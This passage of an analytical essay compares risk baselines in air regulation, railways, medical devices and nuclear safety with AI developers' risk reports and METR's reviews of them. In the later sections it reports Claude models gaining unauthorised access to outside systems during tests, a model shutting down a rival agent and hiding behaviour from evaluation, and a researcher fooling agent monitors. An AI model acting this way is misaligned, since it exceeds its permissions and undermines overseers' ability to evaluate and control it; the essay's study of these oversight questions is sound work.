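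For a time, the EPA exempted small contributions from this test. A plant in an ordinary area automatically passed for PM2.5 (particles up to 2.5 micrometres across) if it would add less than 0.3 micrograms to the annual average. The increment was 4, so fourteen plants that each added 0.29 would all have passed but together exceeded it. A federal appeals court struck down the automatic exemption in 2013, after the EPA conceded that the exemption left permit authorities too little discretion.

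### The fight over the baseline date

Where air pollution is rising, a later baseline date gives a higher baseline and so a higher ceiling. Industrial developers therefore prefer late dates, and environmentalists prefer early ones.

Congress defined the baseline as the air quality when the first company in an area applied for a permit. This was practical because Congress had also required that first applicant to measure the air. The EPA at first used a single date for the whole country, 7 August 1977, arguing that Congress's method would create thousands of areas with different starting points. The courts rejected the single date because it departed from Congress's definition.

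The later rules compromise by treating large and small sources differently. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, PM2.5 from any large plant whose construction began after 20 October 2010 counts against the increment everywhere, while PM2.5 from smaller sources counts only from the date of the first complete permit application in the area. The fixed date stops a large plant from becoming part of the baseline just because it was built before anyone measured the air.

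Mistakes in the baseline carry over into the ceiling. If the true PM10 concentration is 20 but someone measures 10, the ceiling is 27 and leaves room for an increase of only 7. If someone measures 30, the ceiling is 47 and leaves room for 27. Stensvaag points out that a company might even welcome a baseline that is too low. He imagines two competitors that want to process oil shale in the Rocky Mountains. The first to get a permit could use up so much of the increment that the other can't build.

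The programme has at least made companies account for the slow deterioration of clean air, which a limit on the total alone had allowed. But it became so complicated that Stensvaag doubts anyone can say definitively how it has worked. The evidence is scattered across the country in tens of thousands of documents on many hundreds of permits. The limits on the total have not been met everywhere either. When he wrote, more than 125 million Americans lived in places that violated at least one national standard.

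### Two principles for railways

GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, French for "globally at least as good") is the principle that a new transport system must not be more dangerous overall than a comparable existing one. The word "globally" allows trade-offs, so a driverless metro could be slightly harder to evacuate if it also had fewer collisions. Williams and colleagues cite GAMAB as a use of marginal risk in another industry.

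GAMAB is stricter than AI developers' marginal tests because it allows no increase in risk, while they allow a small one. If engineers apply it correctly, no system in a long series of replacements can be more dangerous than the first. But it gives no reason to think the first system was safe enough.

The German principle of minimum endogenous mortality sets an absolute limit. Engineers start with the death rate of children aged about 5 to 15, the age group least likely to die. The European railway standard EN 50126 put this rate at 2 in 10,000 per year. A new system may add at most 5% of that rate, or 1 in 100,000 per year, to any individual's risk of death.

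The two principles can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose an old railway line exposes regular passengers to a yearly risk of death of 3 in 100,000, and its replacement would reduce this to 2 in 100,000. The replacement would satisfy GAMAB but exceed the absolute limit. If the old line's risk were instead 1 in a million and the replacement's 5 in a million, the replacement would meet the absolute limit but fail GAMAB.

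The absolute limit is itself based on a comparison with a death rate that railway companies hardly influence. The NRC's limits similarly derive from the goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the other risks people face. A company can't loosen a limit like this by pointing to a careless competitor, as it can with a competitor baseline. Such a limit can still become outdated. Child mortality in western Europe has fallen well below 2 in 10,000, so 5% of today's rate would be a stricter limit.

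Neither railway principle requires adding up the risk from different systems. If twenty systems each added 1 in 100,000 to the same person's risk, together they would add as much as the death rate the engineers started from.

### Medical devices and the drift of comparisons

Since 1976, American manufacturers have been able to sell many medical devices by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, rather than proving directly that it is safe and effective. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the manufacturer must show that the device is as safe and effective as the older one.

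The older device may have reached the market through the same kind of comparison, and so may the device before it. The chain can lead back to a product sold before 1976, which the FDA never had to assess. The newest device may have little in common with the first, even if each one closely resembles the one before it.

Hip implants with a metal ball and a metal socket are the best-known example. They existed before 1976, so later manufacturers could use them for comparison. DePuy obtained clearance for its ASR hip this way, without a clinical trial. In 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the ASR's ancestry in the *New England Journal of Medicine* through nearly a hundred earlier devices.

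Metal debris from the ASR hip implant could damage the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled the implant in August 2010, after about 93,000 people had received one. In England and Wales, roughly one patient in eight had needed another operation within five years. Doctors there and in Australia knew this because national registries recorded hip implants and repeat operations. The United States had no comparable registry at the time.

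*Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, a 2011 report that the FDA commissioned from the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, concluded that the FDA's clearance process could not test devices for safety and effectiveness as long as the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device. The report recommended replacing the process but did not claim that devices already on the market were unsafe. The FDA kept the process, but in 2016 it required manufacturers of metal-on-metal total hip replacements to provide direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

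Under both substantial equivalence and GAMAB, a new product should be as safe as an old one. Railway engineers usually compare a new line with one whose accident record is known, but a device manufacturer could choose an older device that nobody had tested properly. Even a strict rule that a new product be no worse than an old one is therefore only as reliable as the evidence about the old one's safety.

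### What could work for AI

| System | Starting point | Limit on the increase | Limit on the total | Who keeps the tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor changes | The plant as it is now | 1 in 100,000 per year | 1 in 10,000 per year for each reactor | The operator, with NRC review |
| Clean air | Air quality at a baseline date | A fixed amount per pollutant | The national standard | Permit authorities |
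| Railways | A comparable existing system | No increase (GAMAB) | 1 in 100,000 per person per year for each system | No one across systems |
| Device clearance | An earlier device | No loss of safety, in principle | None | Registries, where they exist |

The air programme's easiest feature to copy is its fixed baseline date, which OpenAI and Anthropic already use in some of their thresholds. Developers would do better to agree on a single year, because the same attackers have access to all their models, whereas areas with separate air have some reason to use separate dates. The air programme also shows why someone should measure the baseline while it still exists. A study run today can block chatbots in its control arm, but it can't restore the web as it was in 2021.

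Developers could also set a numerical limit on the increase if they state it as a change in test results. It would be more valuable to make the permitted increase depend on the total, as the NRC does, and this doesn't always require a precise estimate. When changes are very small, the NRC treats warning signs as enough reason to focus on reducing the total instead of permitting increases, and AI developers could do the same. For AI, these signs might be a partial risk estimate above a tolerable level, a discovery that safeguards are easy to bypass, or a serious attack.

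A limit on the total is much harder to transfer to AI. The NRC's Region II spans a factor of ten, while Murray and colleagues' range for ransomware damage spanned a factor of about 200. A range that wide could cover all of Region II and extend well into the regions on either side.

Reactor risk estimates are uncertain as well, but they describe one machine, and mechanical failures don't target the weakest plant as an attacker might. Air pollution is easier still to total because a monitor can measure the combined effect of all the factories. Because attackers can switch between AI models, a total for AI would similarly have to measure what people can do with all available models together.

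No one currently keeps a tally of this kind, but a government institute that tests models from several companies could. It would also have to publish its results in one place to avoid scattered records like the air programme's.

A registry of actual harm, like the ones for hip implants, could help with fraud, bad medical advice and common cyberattacks, but it would be of little use for rare catastrophes. Surgeons could see the ASR's failures within a few years because they affected so many patients. A disaster with a yearly probability of 0.37%, as in the example with five models, happens about once in 270 years on average, so an empty registry would be poor evidence of safety.

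Applying one of the NRC's rules to AI would not require an estimate of total risk. Under this rule, NRC staff may be flexible near a limit, but operators that approve their own changes may not. AI developers usually approve their own releases, so they could similarly commit in advance to numerical limits on test results and let only an outside body grant exceptions.

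## What do risk reports state, and what should they state?

Outsiders can hold a developer to a limit on risk only if the developer publishes its judgement of the risk and enough evidence to check it. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available models, as well as internal models that could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

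### What Anthropic has promised to report

For each threat, Anthropic promises to analyse the "remaining absolute risk", the risk left after its safeguards. It must then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. It also promises to acknowledge when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if the model adds little risk because other developers' models are dangerous too. Under this rule, the developer of Model 5 in the earlier example couldn't report the 0.08 percentage points its model adds and omit the 0.20%.

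Further duties apply if Anthropic finds that the risk from AI across the industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own systems add little. It must then report

1. how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors,
2. how these comparisons affected its risk assessment,
3. what benefits come from keeping its models available or building more advanced ones, and
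4. what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve a risk report. If the argument about marginal risk plays a major role in the report, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, must also approve the report. This makes the argument harder for Anthropic to use than its other arguments, although all the approvers are part of the company's own governance.

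Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This is a post-AI baseline, but the word "unavoidably" leaves unclear which systems' risks the baseline includes. The word fits an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied better than it fits a rival's closed model, which the rival could withdraw.

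### A second meaning of "absolute"

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, uses "absolute" in another sense, to mean the risk that would exist across the industry if all developers had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. It uses "marginal" to mean the risk that Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems.

A clear advantage of the hypothetical version is that a developer can't improve its figure by pointing to a careless rival, but this version also leaves out the danger from that rival. In an earlier example, 100 well-informed attackers could choose among four developers' models. Three developers had safeguards that stopped 95% of attacks, while the fourth developer's safeguards stopped only 40%. One of the three strict developers could calculate the following figures.

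| Quantity | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|
| Added by the strict developer's model | 0 |
| If every developer had the same safeguards as the strict one | 5 |
| Actual total | 60 |

The strict developer could report both of the quantities that Anthropic defines, 0 and 5, without ever mentioning the 60.

Anthropic might omit the four additional analyses for the same reason. It has to provide them only if it judges the industry-wide risk from "AI systems such as ours" to be high. If it took this to mean the hypothetical figure of 5, it wouldn't have to compare itself with its competitors even when a competitor was the main danger. It could prevent this by basing the requirement on the actual total.

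### The ratings of February and August 2026

Anthropic published its August *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one reader's commentary, notes that two of the four ratings rose but none exceeded "low".

| Threat | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings ("sabotage" in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
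| Automated research | Very low | Low |
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Higher, but not above low |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Not raised |

Only the ratings for misalignment and non-novel weapons rose. The commentary describes automated research as staying at "low", but Anthropic's February summary rated it "very low". The mismatch probably arose because the detailed section in February used "low for the time being" instead. Without a definition of either term, readers can't tell whether the rating changed.

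The February summary gives one rating per threat and doesn't divide it into marginal and absolute parts. The ratings in both reports were low enough that Anthropic didn't have to provide the four additional analyses or ask the board and the trust for approval.

In February, Anthropic gave one figure for the size of a harm. The company prioritises sabotage that could greatly raise the probability of a later global catastrophe, for example by 50% or more. This increase is relative, and no starting probability is given, so the figure doesn't show how large the absolute increase would be.

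The rating for non-novel weapons rose because Anthropic discovered a gap in its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with Claude. In February, Anthropic had listed those classifiers among the safeguards behind its rating. The reliability of an estimate of risk after safeguards depends on the evidence that the safeguards are running.

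### Why the misalignment rating rose

*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the higher rating to recent cybersecurity incidents. These were probably the ones it had disclosed two weeks earlier. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without Internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the Internet.

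The Japanese ITmedia news report *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* also attributes the change to the models' behaviour in controlled tests. When several Claude agents had to compete in a shared workspace, Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. It also hid some of its undesirable behaviour from evaluation.

The rating therefore rose at least partly because Anthropic learned more about models it already had. The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model at the centre of the February report. Anthropic found it only in August, after a first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic didn't know about this incident when it rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible" in February.

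A comparison with rivals would not have revealed any of this. In the August report, Anthropic supports its misalignment rating with eight claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. None of the claims mentions another developer's model. The report also covers Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release. Such a model has no system card describing its risks to users, but it could still do damage inside the company.

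### What METR accepted and what it rejected

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe through automated research was very low in February, but found that Anthropic had not presented enough evidence for that conclusion.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for the results to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The central question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 49% would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous "unlikely" couldn't show that the chance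 was very low.

Five employees at first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, but did not contact people whose answers implied less risk. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

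METR also rejected Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems ran all the experiments and humans chose only the overall direction.

METR agreed with the rating because of other evidence. METR's own tests suggested that the model wasn't capable enough, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. Those months came after Anthropic issued its rating, so the lack of reports supports the rating only in hindsight.

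METR also accepted Anthropic's claim that absolute risk would still be very low if all developers had similar models and practices. This was easier to accept for automated research than it would be for weapons, because a model that can't automate research can't do so for anyone, whereas a model that knows a lot of biology is safe only where its safeguards work.

METR reviewed the August report's sections on misalignment and automated research separately. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight". Mowshowitz, in the contents list for *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes METR's position as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

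METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was much more in-depth. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The baseline explains part of this disagreement. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a November METR report, which concluded that development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI. Both statements could be true. For example, if the pace has doubled since earlier years but would have risen by 20% without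 AI, research is only about 1.67 times as fast as it would be without AI (2 / 1.2).

METR's access and independence varied between the three reviews.

| Section reviewed | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February | A non-public supplement and answers to questions | Veto and redaction |
| Misalignment, August | Only the internal version of the report | Veto and redaction |
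| Automated research, August | The private report and extensive internal data | Redaction of non-public information |

Anthropic made no redactions in the first two reviews. An unused right to veto still matters, because a reviewer may word criticism more cautiously, and the public would not necessarily learn of a review that the company had blocked. For the third review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

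Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk, both at once. The trust can also request a review. Anthropic has therefore done more than its policy requires so far, but it also decides whether a model crosses the threshold.

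### How other developers report

OpenAI and Google DeepMind report risk mainly in system cards and similar documents about single models. If a developer reports only whether a model has reached a threshold, the result has the same baseline as the threshold. For OpenAI's biology threshold, that baseline is the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's 2025 biology threshold has no stated baseline, so a reader who learns that a model fell short of it still doesn't know what the model was compared with.

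OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss compared the model with the fixed threshold and with other open-weight models. Neither comparison shows how much risk all those models pose together.

METR has come closest to assessing several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examines the danger from AI agents the companies use internally. The main question was whether such agents could start a rogue deployment, operating outside the company's control. The assessment covers only this one threat, so it can't give a total for the risk from weapons or cyberattacks.

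METR has also tested safeguards from inside Anthropic, where one of its researchers spent weeks testing the software that monitors AI agents for severe misbehaviour. According to METR's progress report for June 2026, the researcher acted in place of an AI model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same.

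A system card is a poor place for findings like these because a company publishes it when it has a product to sell and a release date to meet. It also comes too late for risks from internal use, which begin before release.

### What Alaga and Chen recommend

Alaga and Chen's paper on pre-AI and post-AI baselines mainly recommends that developers make clear which kind of baseline they use and be ready to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

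A developer could state the baseline by adding a few words to each claim. "Low marginal risk" could become "low marginal risk compared with the models available on 1 June 2026". This takes almost no effort and would have prevented much of the confusion described so far. But the developer also has to specify whether the baseline includes its own older models and how well other companies' safeguards are assumed to work.

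The second recommendation requires much more. A developer can't reduce aggregate risk in time unless somebody estimates it, decides what level is unacceptable, and knows which measures would lower it. Restricting access takes days, but agreeing on joint safeguards with competitors could take years, so the developer has to start well before the risk reaches the limit. In the example with five models, suppose the limit is 0.40% and each release adds about 0.08 percentage points. If the developer waits until the total is 0.37%, the next release will exceed the limit.

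### Cost, secrecy and false precision

The most practical objection to fuller reports is the amount of work they require. The August report is 186 pages long. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic measuring the pace of its research, which is 44 person-weeks on one threat at one company. A developer that had to repeat such work for every model and every baseline might do all of it badly.

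Still, the four figures for Model 5 don't require four studies. An assessor who has estimated the risk without modern AI, before the release and after it can calculate both marginal risks by subtraction. Only the share of harm that involves the new model needs separate work. Developers could also share the cost of measuring a fixed baseline, because novices with only the tools of 2021 perform the same whichever company pays for the study.

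Secrecy is a harder problem. A developer that reports its marginal risk has to describe its rivals' capabilities and safeguards, which it knows only in part, and it may have reasons to conceal its own. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report on the pace of research. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their AI research. This concern is reasonable for safety as well as commercial reasons, since faster research elsewhere could increase the total risk. But the redaction leaves the public unable to check a finding that the industry is discussing.

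An outside body that sees confidential information from several companies could make the comparisons without publishing the details. METR's work with four companies suggests this is feasible. But METR's access depends on the companies' goodwill, and critics quoted by Mother Jones doubt it can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. A regulator with a legal right to the information would be in a stronger position.

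The last objection is that nobody knows enough to justify a figure such as 0.08 percentage points. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even a few months ahead. She also says that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute.

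Readers can draw very different risk estimates from the same verbal probabilities. Anthropic's August rating rests partly on the claims that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it exists. Suppose a model with such misalignment would cause a catastrophe unless the safeguards stopped it. A reader who takes the two phrases to mean 2% and 60% gets a risk of 0.8% (2% × 40%). One who takes them to mean 0.1% and 80% gets 0.02% (0.1% × 20%), which is 40 times lower. Both could accept Anthropic's claims and still disagree about whether the company should be allowed to continue.

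A wide numerical range is less likely than a word to hide such a disagreement, and later evidence can contradict the range. If an assessor has no basis even for a range, as may be true of loss of control, it would be more honest to say so and report the evidence than to invent a number.

### A model entry

The developer of Model 5 could publish the entry below for one kind of disaster. The dates, ranges and estimates are invented. The developer released the model on 2 June 2026, and all figures are yearly probabilities or changes in them.

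| Quantity | Estimate | Plausible range | Baseline or date | Assumption about substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk over available models | 0.08 points | 0.01 to 0.42 points | Models 1 to 4 with their safeguards, 1 June 2026 | Of 20 disasters involving Model 5, 12 would have happened with an older model |
| Marginal risk over the pre-AI baseline | 0.27 points | 0.09 to 0.81 points | The tools of 2021, without modern AI | Without modern AI, attackers would use the tools of 2021 |
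| Absolute risk of Model 5 | 0.20% | 0.07% to 0.60% | No baseline; the year from 2 June 2026 | None; includes disasters that another model could have caused |
| Total risk | 0.37% | 0.12% to 1.11% | No baseline; the year from 2 June 2026 | Attackers can choose among all five models |

The developer thinks all the probabilities might be three times too high or too low, which accounts for the whole range in the last three rows. The range in the first row also reflects the developer's uncertainty about how many attackers could have succeeded with an older model. If 16 of the 20 disasters would have happened anyway, Model 5 adds 0.04 points, and if only 6 would have, it adds 0.14. Dividing the lower figure by three and multiplying the higher one by three gives a range from about 0.01 to 0.42.

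The marginal risk over available models is therefore the least certain of the four figures relative to its size. The top of its range is more than 30 times the bottom, compared with 9 times for the others. It is also the only figure that changes if the developer is wrong about how easily attackers could switch to an older model.

Readers can calculate the earlier risk levels by subtracting either marginal figure from the total. The developer should add a note that Model 5 doesn't account for all of the 0.27 points.

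A few further assumptions belong beneath the table. The developer assumes that Model 5's classifiers cover all traffic, including contractors' conversations, and says when someone last checked this. It also assumes that the weights remain secret and that the release doesn't make competitors hurry. Finally, it names the outside reviewer and states what the reviewer was allowed to see and whether the developer could block publication.

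Finally, the entry needs an expiry date and a plan. The developer could promise a new estimate after six months, or sooner if a more capable model comes out or a safeguard fails. It could also commit to restricting access to Model 5 if the estimate of total risk reached 0.40%. If the older models stayed available, this restriction alone could lower the total only to about 0.29%, and any further reduction would depend on the other four developers.
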